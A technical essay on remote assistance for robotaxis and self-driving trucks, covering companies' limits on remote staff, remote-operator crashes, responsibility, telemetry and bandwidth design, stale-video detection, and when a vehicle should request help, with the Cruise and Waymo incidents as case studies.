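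No concept did well in every scenario. Shared control came last for the false obstacle, probably because its collision avoidance would react to the same false detection that had stopped the vehicle. It came first for the left turn, where the gap in traffic keeps changing and half of the experts thought correcting the perception could not help at all. Brecht and colleagues recommend combining perception modification and collaborative planning in one system, with shared control for cases where those fail.

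The ranks are the experts' opinions of concepts that nobody had built for the workshop. The experts also assumed that direct control and trajectory guidance had no collision avoidance, which counted against both. The study supports the need for several kinds of instruction more strongly than it supports their exact order.

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people with no experience of remote control to guide simulated vehicles through road works on a fast three-lane road. Each participant handled between one and four requests at once and had 120 seconds to resolve them. Usability scores, out of 100, averaged 82 for choosing a suggested path, 65 for placing waypoints and 58 for drawing a path with the mouse. Participants reported the least workload when choosing a suggested path. They missed the most requests when drawing a path, especially with four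 vehicles waiting.

Part of this advantage came from the set-up. At the normal zoom level, getting a vehicle through took at least three inputs by choosing a suggested path, seven by setting waypoints and ten by drawing. The simulated vehicles always had paths to suggest, and the network had no latency. The result therefore applies when the vehicle can plan but lacks permission or confidence, and is little evidence about cases where it has no usable plan.

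In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) tested commands such as "Bypass from Left" on 14 people, 12 of whom had operated unmanned ground vehicles. All but one thought guiding a vehicle with such commands was realistic and desirable. One participant estimated that commands would be enough in 7 out of 10 cases and that the rest would need manual driving. This is an experienced guess, because the participants only clicked through a prototype made of still screens. Several were unsure about "Progress Slowly", and one asked whether the vehicle would move a fixed distance and stop. An instruction needs a defined end as well as a defined start, or the on-board agent may not act as the operator expects.

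### What seven companies allow

The companies that answered Senator Markey in February and March 2026 have settled on different parts of this range.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Direct control of the vehicle's motion |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes | None |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path, or direct the vehicle to move or stop | None |
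| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" in unusual situations | None |
| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | None |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | None in normal service, but a 2 mph nudge exists for stopped vehicles |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, or nudge the vehicle a short distance | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |

Interiano told the senator that Aurora's trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so an operator's mistake cannot directly affect those controls. The first six companies in the table all said that the ADS can reject or override unsafe input from remote staff. May Mobility added in its letter that the ADS may also adjust or delay a suggestion. May Mobility's staff can approve choices that take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior".

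Waymo's letter describes the nudge as a safeguard for a vehicle that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained employee in the United States can prompt the vehicle to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, staff had used the nudge only in training. The fixed speed and steering angle leave the vehicle's planner little to decide, although Waymo says it has no remote drivers. Under Shi and colleagues' rule, the nudge would count as remote driving if the command goes straight to the controller. Waymo does not explain where the command enters the software or whether the ADS can refuse it.

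Tesla goes further and lets an operator take direct control, but according to its letter, only after every other intervention has failed and the ADS has granted access. The vehicle must be moving at no more than 2 mph when the operator takes over, and the system then caps its speed at 10 mph. A later passage is stricter, allowing direct input to begin only from a standstill. The system also limits acceleration, and it checks the connection and the vehicle's health before accepting commands. Tesla says direct control lets an operator promptly move a vehicle out of a bad position without waiting for a field crew. This is a real benefit, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. The letter's examples of safety conditions do not include checking the operator's steering against obstacles.

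### Crashes during remote driving

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counted five crashes by Tesla's remote operators in federal reports by 15 October 2026. Two happened in Austin, with a safety monitor aboard and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July 2025 the monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. Gadget Review's *Tesla Robotaxi Teleoperators Are Crashing Cars Into Fences and Barricades* puts the speed at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator drove into a construction barricade. In May a vehicle that needed help to leave a dead-end road in Houston went onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports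 that this was the first crash Tesla formally coded as remote operation.

Companies file these reports only after crashes, so every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, as Lambert points out. Calculating a crash rate would require the total number of takeovers, which Tesla did not give the senator. Its March 2026 letter also left out both Austin crashes, although the senator had asked about crashes in which remote staff played a part.

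The reports show that a speed cap is not enough to prevent a collision. The fence crash happened below Tesla's limit, although the limit probably made it less severe. Shared control is meant to prevent collisions with fixed objects such as the fence, the barricade and the stump. In earlier experiments that Brecht and colleagues reviewed, operators had fewer collisions with shared control than with direct control. It might have prevented these crashes if the vehicle had detected the objects. But it could also have left a vehicle stuck if the vehicle had called for help because of a false detection.

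### Who answers for a bad instruction

Six of the companies describe responsibility in much the same way. They say that the ADS performs the whole driving task and that remote staff only give it advice, which it can refuse. Waymo titled its public statement *Advice, not control*. Waymo adds in its letter that a vehicle may request context even when it could confidently proceed alone. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxi will not act on guidance that conflicts with reality if the operator's picture of the scene is out of date.

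In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman rejects the position these letters share, though the essay does not discuss them. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, writes that remote assistants may have to decide what a traffic signal shows, whether a shape on the road is a person, when to enter an opposing lane, or whether a vehicle can move after a crash. Koopman considers these life-and-death driving decisions, whether or not the person has a steering wheel, because the test is "whether the remote operator's decision can cause harm to road users". If the law treats the computer as the driver, Koopman argues, the person who made the harmful decision is not responsible for it, and a computer cannot be held to account in any useful sense.

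The companies' position depends on whether the ADS can find reasons to refuse an instruction without relying on the operator's answer. It usually can when the operator suggests a path, because its sensors can detect a cyclist entering that path whatever the operator said. It may not be able to when the operator reports the colour of a traffic light, since the vehicle may have requested help because its own cameras could not identify the colour. Koopman cites a Waymo vehicle that ran a red light in January 2024 after a wrong command from a remote operator. A correction to the vehicle's perception is even harder to refuse, because it instructs the vehicle to disregard the evidence it would need to justify refusing.

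Lidar might still detect a pedestrian whom an operator had dismissed as a shadow, but this helps only if the software lets the lidar's detections override the operator's instruction. Koopman addresses this with the case of a Cruise vehicle that hit a city bus, apparently because behaviour based on its cameras overruled the lidar's detections.

Koopman's claim that nobody would be responsible is less secure. The main example is Oklahoma, where the law makes the ADS responsible for breaking traffic rules, but that does not by itself settle whether an injured person could sue the company. The claim is also weaker outside the United States. In Germany, for example, the technical supervisor has a legal duty to enable a manoeuvre only if it does not endanger traffic. Koopman's worst case, an unlicensed teenager abroad with one day of cursory training who clicks "proceed" to save time, is a prediction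 about what competition will do to costs. The companies describe different staff today, but that does not refute the prediction.

The companies can therefore be right that the ADS is driving, even if the operator sometimes makes the decision that safety depends on, as Koopman argues. Koopman has the better argument for any instruction that the vehicle cannot check itself.

Koopman considers two ways to assign responsibility. The one Koopman prefers is to hold the manufacturer accountable for negligent driving whenever the computer is engaged, even if it followed bad advice. A computer that cannot cope would have to hand over fully to a qualified human driver. The alternative is to hold the remote assistants accountable. Koopman advises strongly against this, because they could end up taking the blame for a system that gave them a poor view and little control. At a minimum, Koopman wants American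 states to:

- require a licence for the type of vehicle
- require defined training, with records and periodic tests of skill
- require remote staff to work in a specified jurisdiction, such as the state where the vehicles run
- require logs that identify the person in each remote session
- name the manufacturer as the main responsible party for any mishap, unless a remote driver had full control with a wheel and pedals
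- give computer drivers the same duties as human drivers, with the manufacturer answering for any breach.

The companies already do some of this voluntarily. All seven told the senator that they log remote sessions, and all but Motional mentioned a driving licence. Aurora asks for a basic licence, but Koopman would require a commercial one for heavy trucks. About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, which would conflict with a rule that tied them to the state where the vehicles operate.

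Making the manufacturer liable for bad advice is the proposal that would most affect the on-board agent's design, but none of the seven letters accepts it. A manufacturer that had to pay for the consequences of bad advice would have a strong reason to restrict the instructions that its vehicles accept but cannot check.

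## Reporting the vehicle's condition and surroundings

A remote operator relies almost entirely on what the vehicle sends, so a misleading report can lead even a careful operator to give a harmful instruction. Fleet software at the operations centre also uses the reports, but it needs a little data from every vehicle all day, whereas an operator needs a lot from one vehicle for a short time. Mobile networks cannot carry everything the sensors produce, so the on-board agent sends some data continuously, sends some only when an event occurs, and stores the rest until someone requests it.

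### What to send, and when

A reasonable division for a robotaxi looks like this:

| Data | When the agent sends it |
|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Continuously, about ten times a second |
| Position, speed and acceleration | Continuously |
| Driving mode and remaining capabilities | On every change, with regular repeats |
| Faults | At once, with the full list at intervals |
| Planned path, detected objects, reason for stopping | Throughout a session with an operator |
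| Compressed video | From the request, or shortly before it, until the session ends |
| Raw lidar and full-quality video | Only when someone asks |

The continuous data let the operations centre notice problems that the vehicle has not reported. The *Vehicle status* guide for Autoware, an open-source ADS, suggests using speed and acceleration to find vehicles that are stuck or have braked suddenly. The planned path lets a person object before the vehicle moves, and Autoware publishes the path a planning module is about to take so that users can interrupt it.

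Engineers disagree about whether to send small status fields only when they change or at a fixed rate. Autoware's */vehicle/status/gear_status* specification recommends sending the gear only when it changes, but many implementations send it periodically. If the agent sends only changes, silence can mean either that nothing has changed or that the sender has crashed. Sending each change immediately and repeating the current value every second removes most of that doubt and uses almost no data.

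Stored data let an operator who joins late see how the situation arose. *Systems and Methods for Dynamic Data Buffering for Autonomous Vehicle Remote Assistance* (Eperjesi, Huang and Zhukov, 2022), a patent application by Uber, describes a vehicle that starts saving sensor data on board, or sending them to a remote store, before it requests help. It does this once its confidence that it will need help passes a threshold, for example when it detects a fallen tree ahead or enters an area that its map marks for frequent requests. Passing a second threshold can change the quality or frequency of the data. When the vehicle requests help, it can send the saved data before an operator is free and then add a live stream. The operator can replay the approach. Sending data early wastes network capacity if the vehicle solves the problem alone, so saving on board is the better default on a weak link.

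### The data budget

A 1080p camera produces 1,920 × 1,080 pixels per frame. At 30 frames per second and 12 bits per pixel, that is

1,920 × 1,080 × 30 × 12 ≈ 746 Mbit/s.

Compression makes the camera video small enough to transmit. *Support of Teleoperated Driving with 5G Networks* (Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 5G Automotive Association, an industry group, allows 8 Mbit/s for each of four cameras in remote driving, or 32 Mbit/s in total. The paper also cites a European trial that used only 4.5 Mbit/s for all four cameras. A 200-byte heartbeat sent ten times a second needs 16 kbit/s (200 × 8 × 10 = 16,000 bit/s), which is one two-thousandth of the 32 Mbit/s.

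Lidar data is the hardest to fit into the uplink, the connection from vehicle to network. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) give the data rate of a 64-beam lidar as 277 Mbit/s. Driving around Minneapolis, they measured average uplink speeds of 47, 72 and 78 Mbit/s on three commercial networks. Four cameras fit within those averages, but one raw lidar stream needs more than three times the highest of them. The connection was also sometimes worse than average. Frame delay rose by about 48% when the radio channel went from good to poor, and by up to 85% when the phone switched repeatedly between cells.

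*Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an experiment in which a remote driver did see the raw lidar points, but over a 5G campus network. On public networks, the vehicle can process the lidar data itself and send only a list of objects with their distances. This takes little network capacity, but the processing can add more than 100 milliseconds of delay. In *Case for Vehicle-Edge Collaborative Multi-Sensor Data Fusion for Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Zhang, Gurumadaiah and colleagues (2026) split the work between the vehicle, which extracts compact features, and a nearby server, which turns them into objects. Their method halved the traffic on average compared with sending raw sensor data. Half of 277 Mbit/s would still overload all three Minneapolis networks, so a vehicle with such a lidar would need the method's larger savings, which reached 95% at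 best.

The budget also explains why companies do not stream video from every vehicle. For 3,000 vehicles, heartbeats at this rate total 48 Mbit/s, while four-camera video would total 96 Gbit/s. A single radio cell reaches its limit with far fewer vehicles. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues modelled one vehicle sending 32 Mbit/s in a cell with a common 5G configuration and found that the cell needed 60 MHz of radio bandwidth to deliver 99% of the packets within 100 milliseconds. At 14 Mbit/s or less, 30 MHz was enough.

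### Status before video

Status messages are tiny, but video can still delay them. If the link drops to 600 kbit/s while an encoder is still producing 8 Mbit/s, an average video frame of about 267,000 bits takes 0.44 seconds to send. A heartbeat would take less than 3 milliseconds by itself, but one queued behind that frame arrives almost half a second late. With a few more frames in the queue, the operations centre could conclude that the vehicle had failed when video had only delayed its heartbeats. The agent should therefore send heartbeats, mode changes and faults first and give video the remaining capacity.

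In *SEG-JPEG*, Donnelly, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested a delivery vehicle in Oxford that sends each camera stream and message type to its own network port. All of them share one radio link, so something on board still has to decide which packet goes first.

The agent also has to either resend lost messages or skip them. *Open Source Software for Teleoperated Driving* (Schimpe, Feiler and colleagues, 2021) describes the Technical University of Munich's software, which sends commands and lidar data over UDP, a protocol that does not resend lost packets. It sends system status over TCP, which resends them and delivers everything in order. TCP suits fault messages that must arrive but works poorly for heartbeats, because new ones would wait while TCP resent an old one. Autoware likewise distinguishes a "reliable stream", in which every message should arrive, from a "realtime stream",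 in which only the latest one matters.

### Adapting the picture to a weak link

An encoder can lower the bitrate, resolution or frame rate, or crop the picture. The Munich software can change its bitrate, resolution and cropping automatically. If the encoder adapts too slowly, delay builds up, because each late frame holds up the next. Fezeu and colleagues saw this with every streaming method they tried. WebRTC, a video-conferencing system that adjusts its bitrate, had less delay than RTSP, which has no such adjustment, but WebRTC still reacted late. The radio hardware showed signs of trouble well before WebRTC responded, so an agent that passes the modem's measurements to the encoder could help it adapt sooner.

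Lowering every camera equally is wasteful when the operator needs mainly one view. *TAMS* (2026), a streaming design for remotely controlled robot arms, first reserves a minimum for each view and then divides the rest by importance. With a total budget B, V views, a minimum b_min and a weight w_v for each view, where the weights add up to 1, view v gets

b_v = b_min + w_v (B − V × b_min).

If a vehicle has four cameras, a total budget of 2 Mbit/s and a minimum of 0.2 Mbit/s per camera, a front camera with a weight of 0.7 would get 1.04 Mbit/s. The other three would get 0.32 Mbit/s each, so a pedestrian beside the vehicle would still be at least partly visible.

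Donnelly and colleagues measured how much data a poor mobile connection can carry. On a 0.8 km campus route with public 4G coverage, they chose two areas with a weak signal and raised the data rate in steps until the network delay exceeded 5 seconds. They counted the link as saturated once the delay passed 100 milliseconds, because it rose steeply from there. The link saturated at 600 kbit/s in the worse area and at 2,000 kbit/s in the other. Conventional H.264 video needed about 1,000 kbit/s. H.264 saves data by sending occasional complete pictures and only the changes in between, so one lost packet can spoil several frames. At 500 kbit/s, its median delay from camera to screen was an acceptable 195 milliseconds, but the picture became unusable once the vehicle moved. In recorded street footage compressed to the same rate, traces of a pedestrian from an earlier frame stayed on the screen.

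Their alternative sends each frame as a separate greyscale picture, in which software has coloured the people, bicycles and vehicles it detected. It kept the delay at 198 milliseconds at 500 kbit/s, though with 10 frames per second instead of 30. But the colouring covers only what the software finds. A vehicle often needs help because its perception has failed, and an operator who relies on the highlights may then miss the same object.

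### Time stamps, clocks and frozen pictures

A frozen picture is more dangerous than a blank screen because the operator may mistake it for live video and not know to wait. When a robotaxi has stopped at a row of cones, the operator expects the view to change very little. If the video froze five seconds ago, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second has since covered 7 metres, perhaps into the path the operator is about to approve.

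The software should measure the age of every frame and cover the picture when it gets too old. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a mobile robot, records the time at each stage from image capture to display and marks any detection result past a fixed age limit as stale. It keeps each result with the image it came from, because a box drawn around a pedestrian in one frame would be in the wrong place on a later one. The software must also match camera and lidar data in time. If the lidar data arrive 100 milliseconds after the video, a vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in between, and the distances to stationary objects ahead on the operator's screen will be wrong by about that much.

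The time stamp has to record when the camera took the picture. If the agent stamps frames when it sends them, a stalled camera driver can keep delivering the same old picture, and each copy will get a new time stamp. *Zephyron* warns that even the time an image becomes available in memory may differ from the time of exposure. Autoware asks developers to specify whether a time stamp means the time of measurement, update or sending. A frame counter also helps, as does comparing raw images, because sensor noise makes a working camera very unlikely to produce two identical ones.

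Even a correct time stamp is misleading if the two clocks disagree. If the vehicle's clock runs 150 milliseconds ahead of the operator's, a frame that is 200 milliseconds old appears to be only 50 milliseconds old. Fezeu and colleagues synchronised their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which estimates the difference from an exchange of messages and assumes that both directions take equally long, which is often untrue on a mobile network. If the uplink takes 60 milliseconds and the downlink 30, the estimate is off by half the difference, or 15 milliseconds. This error is tolerable for remote assistance, but it uses up part of the 0.2 seconds that German law allows for remote driving. Satellite receivers at both ends avoid the problem while they have a signal. If the clock error has no known bound, *Zephyron* reports only the delay from reception to display and labels it as partial,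 rather than giving a false total.

### A camera fault in Autoware's messages

Autoware's public interface shows how these reports fit together. Suppose that a vehicle is driving itself and its camera fails.

Before the fault, Autoware's *Heartbeat* message goes out ten times a second with a time stamp and a sequence number, so the receiver can detect delayed, lost or out-of-order messages. The sequence number starts again after 65,535, about every 1.8 hours, and the receiver must not mistake this for a restart. Autoware's *Operation mode* message gives the current mode, which is stop, autonomous, local or remote. The last two are manual control, so "remote" here means remote driving. Four flags show which modes are available, and therefore what the vehicle can still do.

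Autoware's *Diagnostics* message reports faults in a graph of which functions depend on which others. In the documentation's example, a camera error spreads to perception and from there to the autonomous mode, while the emergency mode stays "OK" because it depends only on the vehicle's own hardware interface. The agent sends the graph's structure once and afterwards only the error levels, which keeps the regular message short. An error that lasts beyond a set time stays in the report until someone resets it, and a separate field shows whether the fault is still present. An operator can therefore tell a brief dropout from a camera that failed for several seconds and then recovered.

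The autonomous mode flag now changes to unavailable. The state in Autoware's *Fail-safe* message changes from NORMAL to MRM_OPERATING, where MRM stands for minimal risk manoeuvre. The message also includes the type of manoeuvre, such as a comfortable stop. When the manoeuvre ends, the state changes to MRM_SUCCEEDED or MRM_FAILED. If a comfortable stop fails, the vehicle can switch to an emergency stop, but not from an emergency stop to a comfortable one.

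MRM_SUCCEEDED officially means that the vehicle is "in a safe condition". However, Autoware's standard launch configuration does not use the pull-over manoeuvre, so the vehicle may have stopped in a traffic lane. The operations centre therefore has to check the vehicle's position before deciding how urgent the case is.

### Reports that look right and are wrong

Some faults produce no error message. A camera knocked two degrees out of alignment still delivers sharp pictures on time, but it misplaces an object 50 metres away by about 1.7 metres, roughly half a lane. The agent can find such faults by comparing independent sources, for example by checking whether the camera and lidar place the same object in the same direction. "No fault detected" is a more accurate label than "healthy" until tests with deliberate faults have shown how many go unreported.

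A component cannot be relied on to report its own failure, since a crashed program cannot report the crash and a stuck one may keep repeating "OK". A separate monitor should check whether each component's output arrives on time and makes sense, and it should let old reports expire. The *diagnostic aggregator* in ROS, the robotics framework on which Autoware runs, marks reports as stale after five seconds if it has no specific rule for them. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers 69 metres in that time, so anything that affects driving needs a shorter limit. Similarly, heartbeats sent by an independent communications program will continue after the planner has crashed. The agent can prevent this by sending a normal heartbeat only when perception, planning and control have each checked in during the last cycle.

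A single status value can hide uncertainty. If missing speed data appear as zero, the vehicle seems to be standing still, so Autoware forbids using zero or an empty field to mean "unknown". Its */api/vehicle/kinematics* message reports position and speed with their uncertainty, and Autoware also gives each detected object a probability that it exists. An operator's display should keep these figures in some form, because otherwise an object with a probability of 0.5 would look the same as any other.

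Some status messages leave out information that an operator may need. Autoware's *Planning factors* message lists why the vehicle is stopping or turning, but the default software omits reasons from planning modules that it has no category for. The vehicle may stop for a reason that is missing from the report, so an explicit "other reason" would be safer. According to the *autoware_adapi_v1_msgs* documentation on ROS Index, the message about whether the vehicle has initialised its position does not reflect later positioning errors, so an operator's screen should take those from the diagnostics.

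Under Autoware's */vehicle/status/control_mode* specification, the vehicle interface should stop sending the driving mode and report a diagnostic error when the mode is unknown. This is better than repeating the last known mode. But the mode is also meant to be sent only when it changes, and newly connected receivers are meant to get the last value. An operator who joins after the failure would therefore see the old mode as if it were current, so the display must clear the mode whenever the diagnostic error is present.

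## Deciding when the vehicle should ask for help

At most companies, nobody looks closely at a vehicle's reports until the vehicle asks for help. According to Tesla's letter to Senator Markey, its operators cannot connect to a vehicle at will and join one only when the company's software assigns it to them. If the on-board software asks too rarely, the vehicle makes mistakes that a person would have caught, but asking too often leaves vehicles waiting in the road and takes operators' time from vehicles that need it more.

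### What triggers a request

| Trigger | How the software detects it |
|---|---|
| A situation on a fixed list | Perception or the map matches the scene to an entry, such as a person directing traffic |
| Low confidence in perception | An object's type or position stays uncertain over several frames, or two sensors disagree |
| No feasible plan | The planner finds no path that satisfies all its limits |
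| Lack of progress | A timer runs out while the vehicle stands still for no known reason, such as a red light |
| A fault | The diagnostics show that a function is lost or degraded |
| An approaching ODD limit | The software compares the route, weather and time with the limits of the design |
| A collision | Accelerometers register an unexplained jolt, or a tracked object reaches the bodywork |
| A passenger's call | The passenger presses a button or speaks |

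A fixed list of situations is the easiest trigger to test, because an engineer can stage each one and check that the vehicle requests help. Koopman names several candidates, including ambiguous hand gestures, vehicles taking turns at a one-lane bridge, and pop-up construction zones. But the list works only when the vehicle recognises the situation, and it needs regular revision. Motional told the senator that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These shares do not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

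May Mobility has staff approve choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. This can catch manoeuvres that nobody thought to list as needing approval, but it still depends on the vehicle perceiving the scene correctly.

The triggers for a missing plan and a lack of progress do not need a list of possible causes, because they respond to the result of a problem. However, they are slow. The simulated vehicle at the smoking manhole cover stood still for 25 seconds before requesting help. They also do not detect when a vehicle is driving smoothly in the wrong place.

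A moving vehicle has to ask for help early. If an answer takes 10 seconds, a vehicle travels about 140 metres at 50 km/h before the answer arrives, or about 290 metres at 105 km/h. It can ask early enough about an ODD limit on a map, but not about cones that come into view 100 metres ahead, so for those it has to slow down or stop while it waits. Motional says its requests typically come from vehicles that are stationary or moving very slowly.

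A passenger's call is the only trigger in the table that does not depend on the vehicle's own sensors and software. Tesla's riders, for example, can request help and talk to an operator. But robotaxis often drive between trips with nobody aboard to notice a mistake.

### Predicting a failure before it happens

Software can also monitor the ADS and predict its failures. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because they trained it on normal driving, it rebuilds unfamiliar scenes badly, and a large error serves as a warning. They tested it in Udacity's driving simulator, adding conditions that the driving software had not learned to handle. The system predicted 77% of the resulting collisions and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead.

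In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) trained a predictor on recordings of earlier disengagements. It used only the vehicle's state, such as its speed and steering, and the number of objects the vehicle had detected. It predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with an accuracy above 80%. Both studies show that failures can have detectable warning signs, but they are weaker evidence of how many a current vehicle would catch, because they are several years old and tested systems unlike today's robotaxis.

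A detection rate also means little without the rate of false alarms. Suppose a predictor judges driving in ten-second stretches, and one stretch in 10,000 ends in a failure. If the predictor catches 77% of failures but raises a false alarm in 1% of the other stretches, then over 10,000 stretches, or about 28 hours of driving, it would average about 100 false alarms and less than one correct warning. If every alarm became a request, each vehicle would call an operator needlessly three or four times an hour.

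Six or seven seconds may also be too short for a person to understand the scene and reply. The vehicle can still slow down and start saving data in that time, so a prediction is better used to prepare for a request than to send one.

### When asking is worth the wait

Asking for help is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the wait causes. Let p be the chance that the vehicle's own choice is wrong, and q the chance that the choice is wrong after an operator helps. Let L be the harm from a wrong choice and c the harm from waiting, in the same units.

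If the vehicle acts alone, its expected loss is pL. If it asks, the expected loss is qL + c. Asking is better when

qL + c < pL,

which rearranges to

L(p − q) > c.

Dividing by L gives the threshold for p directly:

p > q + c/L.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robotaxi at the row of cones has a 2% chance of driving into the closed lane, and an operator's help reduces that to 0.5%. If the mistake carries a loss of 1,000 units, asking for help prevents an expected loss of 1,000 × (0.02 − 0.005) = 15 units. On a quiet street, waiting for help carries a loss of 5 units, so the vehicle should ask. In rush hour, with a line of cars behind it, waiting carries a loss of 20 units, so the vehicle should act on its own best choice.

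| Case | L | q | c | Ask when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cones on a quiet street | 1,000 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.010 |
| The same cones in rush hour | 1,000 | 0.005 | 20 | 0.025 |
| A person may be under the vehicle | 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 20 | 0.00502 |

No single confidence threshold suits all three cases. If engineers fixed it at 0.01, the vehicle would ask for help too often in rush hour and too rarely when someone might be underneath it. When someone might be underneath, the possible harm is so great that the delay from waiting for help hardly affects the threshold.

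Waiting for help delays the passengers and the traffic behind, takes up the operator's time, and risks another driver hitting the stopped vehicle. These problems get worse when operators are busy, as they were during the San Francisco blackout. Raising the threshold for asking at such times is reasonable, but the vehicle will then make more mistakes on its own. The vehicle's "own choice" can be to drive on, turn round or take another street, and the rule should compare asking with the best of these options.

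If q is as high as p, asking is pointless even when waiting does no harm. A blurred picture raises q, so a request that would be worthwhile over a good connection may not be over a weak one.

### Confidently wrong

The agent does not know p, so it has to use the software's estimate. Suppose the software misreads the cones and estimates a 0.1% chance of error when the real chance is 30%. The estimate is below every threshold in the table, so the vehicle does not ask for help. With the quiet-street numbers, asking would have been worth 1,000 × (0.3 − 0.005) − 5 = 290 units, far more than in the earlier example. The vehicle is therefore least likely to ask in some of the cases where help would be worth most.

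Lowering the threshold does not solve this, because a threshold low enough to make the vehicle ask about the cones would make it ask about almost everything. Better calibration helps more. When a calibrated vehicle estimates a 2% chance that it is wrong, it is wrong in about 2 cases out of 100, which engineers can check against recorded drives. However, they will have few recordings of the rarest and worst cases, so some triggers, most clearly a collision, should not depend on the vehicle's confidence.

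On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped with her trapped underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate. The vehicle was programmed to pull over after a side impact. It sent a crash alert to Cruise's operations centre but, as Koopman points out, did not wait for a response before it moved. It dragged the woman about 20 feet before stopping again.

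California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay in place after a similar crash. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waiting would have done little harm because the vehicle had already stopped, whereas moving risked a person's life. By the rule above, even a slight doubt about the type of crash would have justified a request for help, but the software treated its diagnosis as certain. The vehicle did the damage by pulling over, which is a standard minimal risk manoeuvre. The alert made no difference because the vehicle's behaviour did not depend on the reply.

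Waiting would not have been enough by itself. Koopman describes a hypothetical in which the robotaxi did pause, but a remote operator missed the signs that someone was underneath and approved the pull-over. A request for help after a collision needs to include a view of the area around and under the vehicle, because without it the operator would also have to guess whether someone is there.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. An empty Waymo vehicle was travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school when a 9-year-old girl ran into the road between two cars in a queue. The vehicle braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.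 A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the vehicle to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

In this case, a person was involved before the vehicle moved again, and that order could have spared the woman in San Francisco. But nobody was trapped under the Waymo vehicle, so the case does not show what it would have done if someone had been. NTSB does not specify how long the vehicle waited or whether it would have moved without directions. Waymo's letter to the senator, sent 25 days later, describes a different design. Alerts for staff to confirm a collision should reach them in about 100 milliseconds, but the ADS "is designed to pull over with or without this confirmation". By that description, the vehicle can move without a person's reply, as Cruise's could. Protecting someone under the vehicle then depends on whether the software can detect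 them, which the letter does not address.

A safer rule would keep the vehicle still after any collision that might involve a person until an operator has looked or the sensors have confirmed that no one is underneath. It would need exceptions for cases where staying could be more dangerous than moving, such as a fire or a stop in a fast freeway lane.

### Waymo's closed lanes and police signals

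A fleet can repeat the same confident mistake, as Waymo's did on freeways in 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one vehicle on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs that they did not recognise. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane.

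According to the report, some vehicles failed to recognise the construction zone, so a trigger for construction zones could not have fired. Others gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. These vehicles may have detected the cones and still driven between them, in which case a rule to ask for help before crossing a line of cones might have worked. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area vehicles, as saying that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. If that means the planner kept switching between plans, the software could have measured the switching and used it as a trigger, but one passenger's impression is weak evidence.

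Waymo's fix improved how its vehicles recognize construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made vehicles slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also enabled "more Remote Assistance capability" for vehicles that had already entered a zone. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June, and passenger rides followed in late July, according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*.

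The remedy did not last. On 5 November three vehicles drove into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame. A day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that in such a "traffic break" patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on so that nobody can overtake. No sign or cone marks the closure, so a driver has to infer it from how the police are driving.

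California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the department called the vehicles an "imminent hazard". The order stays in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. After the order, Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets.

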